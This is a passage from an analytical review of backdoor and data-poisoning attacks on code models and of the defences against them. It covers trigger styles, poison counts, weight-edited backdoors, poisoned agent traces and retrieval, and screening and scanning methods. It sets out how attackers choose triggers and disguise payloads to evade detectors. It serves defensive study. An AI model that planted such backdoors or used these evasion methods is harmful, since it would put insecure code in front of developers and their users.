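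Suppose 5% of a poisoned model's users format their code with Yapf. With the input-validation rates above, about 10% of all relevant completions would be flawed (0.05 × 90.9% + 0.95 × 5.8%), and more than half of these would go to users who don't use Yapf. An attacker with a specific victim can target that person more precisely by checking which style their public code follows.

It is also unclear whose code would contain the trigger. Tran and colleagues say they used Yapf's default configuration, but they treat Yapf and PEP 8, Python's official style guide, as two different styles. According to Yapf's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, the tool has four preset styles, including the default, which is named after PEP 8, and another called "yapf". If the trigger was the "yapf" preset, many people who run Yapf would not produce it.

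The number of accidental matches depends even more on how the poisoned model treats code formatted with Black. This is unknown, because the published rates without the trigger were measured on unformatted code. The poisoned examples also contrasted formatted code with unformatted code, so the model may have learned to respond partly to tidy formatting in general. Its high success rate on altered Yapf settings is consistent with this. If Black also activates the backdoor, the attack reaches a far larger group than Yapf's users. Short files add to the uncertainty, because different formatters often produce the same result when there are no long lines to break.

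An attacker could choose Black as the trigger to reach more people, but the model would then be easier to catch. On the synthetic test set, models trained with Black as the trigger wrote command-injection flaws for 48.4% of unformatted prompts, compared with 24.4% when the trigger was Yapf and 18.1% for the original model. Even with Yapf, a tester who suspects a style trigger can run the same prompts through each popular formatter and see whether the rate of flawed code jumps. If the trigger were a phrase, there would be too many possible phrases to test them all.

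## How poisoned data can reach a code model, and how much is needed

The attacker in *Poison with Style* trains and publishes a model, while the attacker in CodeBreaker can only add files to someone else's training data. Whether CodeBreaker's attacker is a realistic threat depends on how many files the attack needs and whether a victim would collect them.

### Poison rate and poison count

Researchers measure the size of an attack by its poison rate, which is the attacker's share of the training data, or by its poison count, which is the number of crafted examples. CodeBreaker's 160 files are 0.2% of an 80,000-file training set, but they would be 0.0016% of a set of 10 million. If an attack's success depends on the rate, collecting more clean data can protect a model by lowering that rate. If success depends on the count, a huge dataset is as easy to poison as a small one.

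Yan and colleagues doubled the clean data while keeping the same 160 poisoned files, which halved the poisoning rate. With the original dataset, two of the three payload versions had averaged 181.5 insecure suggestions in 400 completions after one pass. With the larger dataset, they averaged 132, a drop of 27%, while the third version showed no such drop. The attack therefore lost some of its effect even though the number of poisoned files stayed the same, but insecure suggestions fell by much less than half.

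Part of the drop may come from extra training rather than dilution. One pass through twice as many files is about twice as much training, and in the original experiments on the Flask flaw, CodeBreaker usually succeeded less often after the second pass than after the first.

The k/N calculation from the first section suggests when each measure matters. Let D be the number of clean files, and c the fraction of them that contain the context that activates the payload. For m insecure files to make up a share r of all the examples in that context, the attacker needs

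m = r × c × D / (1 − r)

If the context is common in ordinary code, m grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. In a dataset of 10 million files with the same mix of code as the CodeBreaker pool, an attacker would need about 12,400 insecure files to supply half of the examples of Flask templates, and about 95,000 to supply half of the examples of certificate checking. If the trigger is a phrase that clean code never contains, c is zero and m does not depend on the size of the dataset. The attacker then needs only enough examples for the model to learn the association.

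This is a rough guide, because an attack can succeed when far fewer than half of the relevant examples are poisoned. But it shows why we can learn little from a result about a rare trigger about an attack that relies on ordinary code.

### The study that needed only 250 documents

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of several sizes from scratch and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a particular rare phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean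 text as the smallest.

This does not show that 250 files could plant a disguised vulnerability in any code model. Almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, but a disguised payload must be correct over several lines or it won't run. The model must also write the Flask payload in place of the safe function it learned from clean code, whereas gibberish can follow any prompt.

The news article *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* quotes Anthropic as saying it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as backdooring code. The article also notes that the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable commercial models.

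The article also reports that 50 to 100 good examples greatly weakened the backdoor and 2,000 nearly eliminated it. Those examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, so a defender would have to know the trigger to write them. The article suggests that the extensive safety training of commercial models might remove such simple backdoors anyway, though the experiments that followed *Sleeper Agents* had mixed results.

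### Public repositories and shared datasets

The CodeBreaker experiments start with the 160 poisoned files already in the training set. A real attacker would first have to put them in a public repository, perhaps one with inflated popularity, and wait for someone to collect it. The attacker would also have to publish more than 160, because the victim may not use every file collected. The researchers used fewer than one in five of the clean files in their pool. If the poisoned files were randomly sampled at the same rate, an attacker would need to publish about 870 for 160 to end up in the training set on average. This is still a modest number for someone who can generate files automatically, but the attacker can't know in advance how a particular victim will sample or filter files.

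The victim also has to be fine-tuning a model. A company that only rents a commercial assistant is exposed through the data its supplier collected, which probably contains far more than 80,000 files. By the calculation above, a larger dataset makes an attack without a rare trigger harder.

Shared datasets reduce this uncertainty. Developers may download a whole collection that someone else has gathered and cleaned, so one contribution can reach many of them. The attacker may pose as a data supplier, as in one of the attacks on agents described below. Developers can inspect a dataset before using it, but a disguised payload may go undetected for the reasons CodeBreaker demonstrated.

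### Downloaded models

An attacker who publishes a finished model controls its entire last round of training before release, so they don't have to worry about other data diluting the poisoned data. The victim downloads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) and runs it or fine-tunes it further.

Several demonstrations suggest that poisoning a code model takes little money or time. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that one person modified on a single GPU, each in 14 minutes to a few hours. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the models added a potentially malicious payload every time. They behaved normally on every other task the author tried, so a company that tested one on its own web application would have found nothing wrong.

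In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted a vulnerability in an open-weight model, which anyone can download, in about an hour and for less than $100. She described the work on X, and *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the main results. She first trained the model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when directly told to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model also produced the flaw in response to new prompts and in subject areas the examples had not covered. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones.

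Paxton-Fear's figure of ten is not comparable to CodeBreaker's 160. She chose the model and ran the training herself, so she could decide how much clean data, if any, to mix with the ten examples. Antipov's report also gives no success rate and does not mention any attempt to get the code past a detector.

An attacker may not need training examples to implant a backdoor. Microsoft researchers implanted one called Lazarus by editing a model's weights directly, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). They changed fewer than ten dormant neurons, parts of the network that rarely activate, so that these responded to a trigger by forcing the model to output an attacker's command. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. An agent with terminal access would then run the command with its existing permissions.

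Lazarus uses no poisoned data, so poison rate and poison count don't apply to it. The attacker instead needs write access to the model's weights, which they could get by compromising an account, a development pipeline or a storage system. Microsoft recommends comparing a model's weights with those of the original. Lazarus changes a few weights a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. The comparison may therefore not reveal a backdoor that someone planted by ordinary fine-tuning, as AISLE and Paxton-Fear did.

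Two specialists at the security company Exabeam disagreed about how alarming Lazarus is. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Gabrielle Hempel said such hidden behaviour matters much more once AI systems can run commands and reach sensitive data. Kevin Kirkwood thought the research justified preparation but said the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He also objected to Microsoft's suggestion that AI agents could audit model weights, because the company had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.

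### Training records from AI agents

Developers train agents on traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. Traces made by people are expensive, so many developers let a powerful "teacher" model work through the tasks and train a cheaper "student" model on the results. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to attack this process:

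- **Poisoned traces.** The attacker supplies traces in which a harmful action follows a trigger.
- **A backdoored base model.** The attacker publishes a model with the backdoor already in it, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.
- **A poisoned environment.** The attacker hides the trigger and some instructions in a web page or in the output of a tool that the teacher will use. The teacher follows the instructions, and the developer trains the student on the resulting trace.

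The last of these requires no access to the dataset or the model. It begins as a prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text it is reading as a command. A prompt injection normally affects only the session where it occurs, but here the student learns to perform the harmful action when it sees the trigger, so the attacker no longer needs the instructions after training.

In the tests of the poisoned environment, 200 of 4,000 traces (5%) were poisoned for an agent that used tools to serve retail customers, and 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) for an agent that browsed the web. Both rates are at least ten times CodeBreaker's 0.2%. An attacker who controls a few web pages could reach such rates only if the teacher visited those pages often, for instance because the developer was collecting traces on a narrow set of sites.

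Boisvert and colleagues report that all three routes worked and that a small number of poisoned traces could make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent the data to the attacker's address during the task. None of the five defenses they tested stopped the attacks. Four were guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or actions, and the fifth was a method that examines model weights. The agents used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

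None of this involved insecure code. To leak data, an agent has to make one tool call with a fixed address, which is probably easier to learn than writing a disguised vulnerability that fits each programmer's code. The result is therefore better evidence that poisoned data can reach a model through traces than that it could make a model write a particular flaw.

*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (12 November 2026), extends the concern to coding agents. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's machine. The harm can come sooner than in CodeBreaker, where a disguised vulnerability does nothing until a programmer accepts it and an attacker later exploits the finished program. A coding agent that executes commands can do damage during the task, before anyone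 reviews the code.

### Code that the model retrieves

Some coding tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of code and documentation for material that resembles the programmer's request and add the best matches to the prompt. An attacker who gets a vulnerable example into the collection can influence the tool's suggestions without changing the model.

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested how well this works when the attacker can guess what programmers will ask for. For each of 85 programming tasks in Java and C, they took safe code, introduced one of ten types of flaw and added comments that falsely described the result as secure. Their attacker could not see the victim's collection, search system, model or defences, and could add only one poisoned example per task.

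The 85 poisoned examples made up 0.7% of a collection that also held 12,053 harmless entries. Each appeared among the top three search results for its task. An attack counted as successful only if the poisoned example reached the prompt and the generated code contained the chosen flaw. Across three language models, the attack succeeded on 68 to 79 of the 85 tasks (80% to 93%).

The 0.7% is almost irrelevant to these results because a search returns only the few closest matches. A single poisoned example can end up in the prompt however many unrelated entries the collection holds. During training, by contrast, a poisoned file competes with every clean file that teaches the opposite. Adding clean code to the searched collection would help only if it matched the request better than the attacker's example, or at least gave the model a safe alternative beside it.

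Gadey and colleagues also tested the attack against CodeGuarder, a defence that retrieves advice about relevant vulnerabilities and adds it to the prompt. The success rate fell to between 40% and 71% (34 to 60 of the 85 tasks). Code Llama followed the poisoned examples most often despite the advice.

These figures apply to tasks the attacker anticipated, and a programmer who asks for something else would rarely retrieve a poisoned example. Some of the successes may also be flaws the models would have written without the poisoned examples. Gadey and colleagues cite a study that found vulnerabilities in 62% of C programs written by language models, although a success here required one particular type of flaw.

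The attacker still has to get the examples into the collection. Gadey and colleagues assume that the victim builds it from public repositories or datasets and doesn't check every entry by hand. Once someone notices the problem, a poisoned collection is much easier to fix than a poisoned model. Deleting an example removes its influence on later prompts, but deleting a poisoned file doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

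### Demonstrations and real incidents

All the attacks above are demonstrations by researchers on their own systems. Semgrep, the company behind one of the static analysis tools in the CodeBreaker study, wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) that there was "no public evidence that widely used open-source models have been deliberately poisoned". That statement does not cover private models that companies fine-tune, which are CodeBreaker's intended targets. In November, Microsoft likewise said that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

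The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Semgrep, which sells security software and so benefits from such concerns, argues in the same article that there is no reliable way to detect a backdoor in a model, particularly one aimed at a specific user. Unpoisoned models also write insecure code, so a company that found a planted flaw would probably fix it without suspecting the model.

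Attacks on AI developers' tools are common, but the known ones use conventional malware:

- **A package for building agents.** On 17 November 2026, someone published two versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package with code that stole passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) puts the package's downloads at 192,534 a month.
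- **Repositories that attack whoever opens them.** In June 2026, according to Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after an attacker used a compromised contributor's account to add malicious configuration files to one of them. The files stole credentials when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code.
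- **A fake extension.** Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension that used the name of Anthropic's coding tool. Its backdoor was one in the older sense, a hidden way into the victim's computer.
- **Malicious model files.** TrendAI's *Exploiting trust in open source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. A model file can carry ordinary program code that runs when someone loads it, and this has nothing to do with what the model learned.

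In all four cases, the harm came from running a program that investigators could find, read and remove. A poisoned model's harmful behaviour is in its weights, so investigators have no malicious line of code to find.

The incidents do show that attackers can get into places from which poison could spread. Whoever took over the contributor's account in the Miasma case could add files to an official Microsoft repository, which people collecting training data could find without the attacker inflating its popularity. But the same access let the attacker steal credentials immediately. To profit from a poisoned completion model, an attacker would have to wait for a victim to collect the files, train on them, accept the payload and release the program, and then find that program. That makes poisoning a poor choice for most criminals, and more plausible for an attacker with a specific target and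 plenty of time.

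## Screening the training data and hardening the model

A company that fine-tunes its own model can try to stop an attack before anyone uses the model, either by removing the attacker's files from the training data or by training in a way that limits what the model learns from them. Stripping comments and scanning for known flaws are ways of screening the data. The screens below mostly check for signs that somebody planted the files, such as unusual internal representations, near-identical copies or out-of-place words, so disguising the vulnerability doesn't automatically defeat them.

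### Why most flagged files are clean

When poisoned files are rare, even an accurate screen mostly flags clean ones. Suppose a hypothetical screen catches 95% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In CodeBreaker's training set of 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned, it would flag 152 poisoned files and about 798 clean ones. Only 16% of the flagged files would be poisoned. This share is the screen's precision:

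precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

Here, s is the poisoned share of the data, r is the recall (the share of poisoned files the screen catches), and f is the false-positive rate.

Reviewing all 950 flagged files at five minutes each would take about 79 hours, and the reviewer might still approve a disguised payload. Discarding them all would remove only 1.2% of the training data. But the company still wouldn't know whether anyone had attacked it, because the same screen would flag about 800 files in a clean dataset.

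The harm from false alarms depends on which clean files the screen removes. The dataset contains about 99 clean files that use Flask's safe template function. If false alarms are spread evenly, the screen removes one of these and leaves about seven of the attacker's 140 insecure files. The insecure share of the Flask examples then falls from 54% to about 7%. If the screen also removed half of the clean Flask files, the share would be about 12%. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the clean files matter much less, and the attack depends mainly on whether the model can learn the backdoor from seven examples. The CodeBreaker experiments did not test this.

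False alarms tend to fall on the files that the defender most needs to keep. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) built training sets of 1,200 Python programs with descriptions and replaced 5% to 20% of the programs with insecure versions that contained no trigger. Semgrep flagged 91 programs in the clean set. After 240 programs were replaced, it flagged only 38 of the remaining clean ones. The other 53 false alarms must have come from the 240 safe programs that were replaced, a rate of 22%, compared with 4% for the rest. Safe and insecure code for the same task often look alike, so a screen can discard the examples that would teach the model the safe version.

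When 5% of the programs were poisoned, Semgrep caught 35 of the 60 insecure programs and flagged 80 clean ones. At the same error rates, it would flag about 93 poisoned files and 5,600 clean ones in CodeBreaker's dataset, so under 2% of the flagged files would be poisoned. Even this estimate assumes that the attacker had not disguised the payload.

### Looking for outliers inside the model

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed using these representations to find poisoned images. A trigger is such a reliable clue to the attacker's chosen answer that the network learns to amplify it, which can move poisoned examples away from clean ones. The method works as follows:

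1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take the representations of all examples with the same label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

For an example x with representation R(x), average representation R̄ and top direction v, the score is

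score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defender has to guess the largest number of examples that might be poisoned, and removes 1.5 times that number. In the image experiments, 250 poisoned pictures, equal to 5% of one label's examples, made the network misclassify about 90% of pictures containing the trigger. Removing the outliers and retraining brought the error rate to within one percentage point of a clean network's.

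The rarer the poison, the further apart clean and poisoned representations must be for the method's mathematical guarantee to hold. The guarantee applies when the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. The averages must therefore be about 11σ apart at 5% poison and about 55σ apart at CodeBreaker's 0.2%. The method can still work at smaller distances, but without the guarantee.

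Code-completion data also has no labels like "cat" or "aeroplane" to divide it into groups. A defender could group files by the library they use, but the attacker's insecure files would make up most of the Flask group. The guarantee requires poisoned files to be a minority, so it would not hold, and the method might remove the clean files as outliers instead.

Activation clustering, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), is a way to find poisoned training examples from a network's internal activity. A poisoned network may give a triggered example and an ordinary one the same answer but process them differently. The defender records the activity of the last hidden layer for each example, reduces it to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two groups, usually with k-means. This method assigns each point to the nearer of two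 centres and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing. The defender then treats one group, typically the smaller, as poisoned. However, k-means finds two groups even in clean data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out.

Spectral signatures had worked well on simple code models, but *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) questioned whether they would catch subtler triggers. Improta tested them against poisoning that uses no trigger, on three small models that write code from descriptions. The table compares spectral signatures with Semgrep.

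| Screen | 5% poisoned (precision / recall) | 20% poisoned (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 5% / 10% | 3% / 2% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 14% / 28% | 50% / 25% |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 7% / 8% | 25% / 12% |
| Semgrep | 30% / 58% | 80% / 62% |

Spectral signatures flagged about a tenth of the data. When 5% of the programs were poisoned, the method's precision for CodeBERT was 5% and its recall was 10%, the same as flagging a tenth of the programs at random. Activation clustering was erratic, and one version flagged 61% of the programs in clean data. Semgrep's recall hardly changed as the share of poisoned programs rose, so its precision improved mostly because more of the programs were poisoned.

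Better settings can help spectral signature detection when the attack uses a trigger. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried 28 settings against nine attacks on models that summarise code in English. In the two-thirds of cases where the usual settings were not the best, the best ones lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 42 percentage points. One attack's success rate fell from 100% under the usual settings to 4.3%.

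The best settings differed between attacks, though, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Every setting also discarded 10% or 15% of the data, which would be 8,000 to 12,000 files from a set the size of CodeBreaker's. Le and colleagues found that the share of poison removed was a poor predictor of how well the attack worked afterwards. One reason may be that the attacks succeeded every time on their undefended models even at a poison rate of 1%, so removing four-fifths of the poison from a set that was 5% poisoned might achieve nothing.

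Yan and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on CodeBreaker's Flask attack, using 20 insecure and 20 safe files. Activation clustering flagged 17 of each. Spectral signatures flagged 14 of the insecure files and 16 of the safe ones, so neither method could tell insecure files from safe ones. But the attacker had written all 40 files in nearly identical pairs, and a real defender would be happy to discard both files in a pair. The test does not show whether either method could pick out the attacker's files among 80,000 ordinary ones.

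### Removing duplicates

CodeBreaker's 140 insecure files consist of seven near-identical copies of each of 20 originals. A filter can find such copies by splitting each file into short sequences of tokens and measuring how many sequences two files share:

overlap = sequences in both files / sequences in either file

If the defender kept one copy of each original, only 20 insecure files would remain, alongside the attacker's 20 safe files and the 99 clean ones. The insecure share of the Flask examples would fall from 54% to about 14%. A stricter filter would also treat each safe file and its insecure version as duplicates and keep only one.

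Yan and colleagues discuss removing near-duplicate files from the training data but did not test it. They argue that an attacker could avoid this defence by making the poisoned files less alike. This might even improve the attack, since Aghakhani and colleagues expected the Simple and Covert attacks to work better with more varied files. Removing duplicates still does little harm to the model's training, because near-identical copies of clean files add little information.

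### KillBadCode and unpredictable code

Programmers write repetitive code, so a simple statistical model can often predict the next token. An inserted trigger can make the code less predictable. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces KillBadCode, a screen based on this effect.

The defender first trains a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on a small set of clean code. KillBadCode then deletes each token in the suspect data in turn and measures whether the rest of the snippet becomes easier to predict. The measure is cross-entropy, H, the average of −log p over the tokens. For each distinct token t, KillBadCode adds up the improvements across the whole dataset:

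total(t) = Σ max(0, H(snippet) − H(snippet without t))

It treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and deletes every sample that contains one of them.

Summing across the dataset matters because the result from a single snippet can be misleading. In one example, removing the ordinary word "hex" helped more than removing the planted token "rb", but "rb" had by far the higher total across the dataset. ONION, an earlier method that examines each snippet separately, flagged 34% to 86% of clean samples in the same experiments.

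The small model also worked better than large ones. In one test, the 4-gram model took 20 minutes, caught all the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Code Llama also caught all the poisoned samples, but it took over 21 hours and wrongly flagged 93% of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model can use the wider context to interpret the code around an odd token, so the token affects its predictions less.

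Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against five kinds of trigger on four tasks: finding defects, recognising similar programs, searching for code and repairing bugs. It caught every poisoned sample in all 20 combinations, with false-positive rates from 0.5% to 23.4%. The paper gives an average false-positive rate of 8.3%, but the 20 results average about 6.8%. After screening, the attacks on defect detection succeeded on 33.5% of triggered inputs, down from 99.2%. That is close to the 30.8% on which a clean model gave the attacker's chosen answer by mistake. In bug repair, one attack still succeeded 15.2% of the time after screening, compared with zero for a clean model. This is hard to reconcile with KillBadCode having caught every poisoned sample.

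The reported precision is also too high for a dataset with 1% poison. With perfect recall and a 3.8% false-positive rate, precision should be about 21%. The paper reports 96%, which is close to what it would be if half the samples were poisoned. At CodeBreaker's poison rate and the average false-positive rate, KillBadCode would flag about 5,400 clean files along with the 160 poisoned ones, for a precision of about 3%.

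An attacker who knows about the screen can choose a more natural trigger. In two tests of such triggers, KillBadCode still caught an average of about 95% and 96% of the poisoned samples. A very common word such as "get" would be hard to detect but made a poor trigger, because it appears in 61% of the Python samples used for code search and so occurs alongside many normal outcomes in training. CodeBreaker's ordinary import trigger had the same weakness in the certificate-checking case.

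KillBadCode has not been tested on code completion or on disguised vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues say it is unsuited to triggers in comments, such as CodeBreaker's most selective one. It might still detect odd tokens in a disguised payload, but these would appear in only 140 of 80,000 files (0.175%), and the lowest poison rate in KillBadCode's experiments was 1%. A formatting style like the one in *Poison with Style* may have no single token that reveals it.

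### When the defender knows part of the attack

A defender who knows the exact trigger or payload can find the poisoned files with a text search. Yan and colleagues tested two ways an attacker might make that search harder.

In the first, they used all three versions of the Flask payload at once, with 140 insecure files for each. After two training passes, they counted how often each version appeared in 400 completions. The counts were 59, 43 and 17 at the highest level of randomness, and 96, 42 and 1 at the lowest, where the version for the ChatGPT website almost disappeared.

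Yan and colleagues conclude that the attack could survive even if the defender found one or two versions. That is plausible, but they did not test it by removing a version and retraining the model. The attack also used a total of 440 poisoned files, nearly three times the usual number. If the three versions shared a trigger, as the test seems to imply, a defender who found one version could look for the text its files had in common and use that text to find the others.

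The second test concerned OSEQL, a method that looks for a trigger by removing lines from the input one at a time. Yan and colleagues used a four-line trigger and then left out its third line. Across three levels of randomness, the number of insecure suggestions fell by 28%, from 258 to 187 out of 1,200. The model's normal randomness could make a drop of this size hard to spot. The longer trigger was also less effective for the attacker, with a best count of 88 insecure suggestions in 400, compared with 138 for the single comment phrase after the same amount of training.

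### Checking where the data came from

A company can restrict whose code it uses instead of inspecting the code itself. It can record the repository, version, account and date for every file, accept only approved sources, and pin the version it downloads so that later changes don't enter the dataset unnoticed. It can also limit how much one account contributes. With a hypothetical limit of five Flask files per account, an attacker would need 28 accounts to supply 140 insecure files. Opening that many accounts is easy, but making them appear to belong to unrelated, established programmers takes more work.

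None of the attack experiments above measured how much such controls help. The argument for them rests mainly on CodeBreaker's threat model, in which the poison arrives through public repositories. Approving sources is not enough, because an attacker can take over a trusted account, as in the Miasma incident. A company using a fixed earlier version of the affected repository would have avoided the malicious files, but one that always downloaded the latest version might not have.

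Several other defences depend on knowing that some data is clean. KillBadCode worked best with about 2,000 clean snippets, which Sun and colleagues took from an established research collection. Fine-pruning also needs a clean dataset, and in the TrojanPuzzle experiments a few poisoned files in that dataset cancelled the benefit of fine-pruning. Good records also make it easier to remove an attacker's files after an incident.

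### Pruning and changes to the loss

In fine-pruning, the defender disables the parts of the network that are mostly inactive on clean code, on the assumption that a backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. This worked much better on GPT-2 than in the TrojanPuzzle study. Yan and colleagues discuss fine-pruning but don't test it on CodeBreaker.

The clean data used for fine-tuning must be free of poison and representative of the code the model completes. A random sample may not contain enough of the relevant code. At the rates in the TrojanPuzzle dataset, 10,000 clean files would include only about four with the safe counterpart to the path traversal payload. A defender could choose files that use many security-sensitive functions, but hardly any clean file would contain a rare trigger phrase, so fine-tuning would not directly train the model to respond differently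 to that phrase.

One defense during training is to change the loss function so that the model learns less from surprising tokens. If p is the probability the model gives the observed token, replacing the usual loss of −log p with 1 − p makes the adjustment to that token's score proportional to p(1 − p) rather than 1 − p. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the adjustment is about a hundred times smaller. An insecure call that the model would hardly ever write then has much less influence. But the model also learns less from unfamiliar names in a company's own code, and learning those names is often the reason for fine-tuning.

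Another approach penalises insecure tokens directly. If q is the probability of an insecure token, adding −log(1 − q) to the loss makes the model less likely to write it. In the k/N calculation, each penalty has the same effect as one more clean file. Reducing the Flask attacker's share from 54% to 5% would take about 2,500 penalties. The defender also needs to know which tokens are insecure, which is difficult when the payload is disguised. If the payload depends on a trigger, the penalties may only affect prompts without the trigger. The CodeBreaker experiments did not test either approach.

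### Training models to write secure code

Some methods try to make a model write safer code whatever the attacker has planted. SVEN uses a learned prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on general training data and 465 security examples covering 23 types of flaw. PromSec rewrites the prompt and scans the resulting code, repeating this until the scanner reports no flaws or the method reaches its limit.

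In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa and colleagues tested whether these methods still worked when the wording around the task changed. One test reversed security advice, for example by replacing "validate inputs" with "disable input validation". Another rewrote comments as a novice's questions. By the methods' own measures, the reversed advice lowered SVEN's security rate by 13 percentage points from 93.7% and SafeCoder's by 8.4 points from 89.0%.

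Tests that ran the code gave much worse results. The table compares the share of expected outputs that CodeQL classified as secure with the share that passed tests for both security and functionality.

| Method | CodeQL: normal / reversed advice / novice question | Tests: normal / reversed advice / novice question |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% / 61.0% / 49.6% | 5.8% / 1.3% / 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% / 71.8% / 37.3% | 3.0% / 2.8% / 1.3% |
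| PromSec | 98.5% / 99.4% / 99.6% | 13.3% / 3.1% / 4.8% |

CodeQL rated PromSec's code almost perfect, although 71% to 76% of its outputs under the altered prompts did not work. SafeCoder's decline came partly from missing answers, which counted as failures. It produced code for 73% of the expected outputs with normal prompts but only 46% with the novice questions. Tessa and colleagues' combined score is higher than the test results alone. That should be impossible, because the combined score also requires code to pass every scanner, so the test results are safer to rely on.

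These experiments do not measure resistance to poisoning. The attacker could only change the prompt, and nobody had planted a payload in the models. Some prompts openly asked for insecure code, whereas a poisoned model can suggest it in response to an ordinary request. The tests also covered 44 types of flaw, while an attacker who poisons a model may want it to produce one specific piece of code that the scanners miss. Tessa and colleagues recommend testing methods like SVEN and SafeCoder separately against data poisoning.

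*Poison with Style* tested SVEN as a defence against poisoning, but only on models that were already poisoned. A company might instead start with a model trained to write secure code and then fine-tune it on public files that include the attacker's. The poisoning would then come after the security training, and neither study tested whether that training would survive it.

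## CodeScan: testing a finished model for planted vulnerabilities

A developer who rents a code model can only send it prompts and read the completions, which security researchers call black-box access. They cannot screen its training data or prune its network. With white-box access, a tester can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. The obvious black-box test is to send many ordinary prompts and scan the completions, but this may find nothing if the payload appears only when a prompt contains a trigger.

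Yan and colleagues published CodeScan at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026. It searches for the payload instead of the trigger, and it adapts an idea from BAIT, a scanner for general language models.

### BAIT and the first token

Suppose an attacker trains a chatbot to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever a trigger appears. The model learns to produce this sentence after the trigger. It also learns to follow each word of the sentence with the next, because training adds up the loss over every token. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tester who supplies the word "We" may therefore get the rest of the sentence without knowing the trigger.

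The k/N calculation from the first section explains why. The context is now the opening of the planted sentence. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training examples, and u the probability that a clean example contains the same opening. If the model has learned the planted sentence perfectly, the sentence should continue with a probability of about

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)u)

With 1% poison and an opening that appears in one in a million clean examples, this is over 99.9%. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound that allows for imperfect learning. For one Llama 3 model with 1% poison, that bound is 0.78 at every step.

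BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first token. It adds the token to each of 20 unrelated clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across them, picks a likely next token and repeats the process. The Q-score is the average probability along the resulting sequence. A high score means the model writes the same thing whatever the prompt, which BAIT treats as evidence of a backdoor.

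Averages over only 20 prompts are noisy. In one poisoned model, the correct word after "We" had an average score of 0.17 with 20 prompts, below 0.26 for "are", but its average settled at 0.68 with 300 prompts. When several tokens have similar scores, BAIT therefore looks one step further ahead before choosing.

In tests on 153 models, BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the tests included three closed OpenAI models, which the researchers poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT doesn't need a model's weights, but it needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens, which a rented service may not provide.

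### Why BAIT fails on code

The argument above works only if the planted sentence has an opening that is rare in clean text, but code payloads often begin with a common keyword. If the opening appears in 1% of clean examples instead of one in a million, the probability above falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

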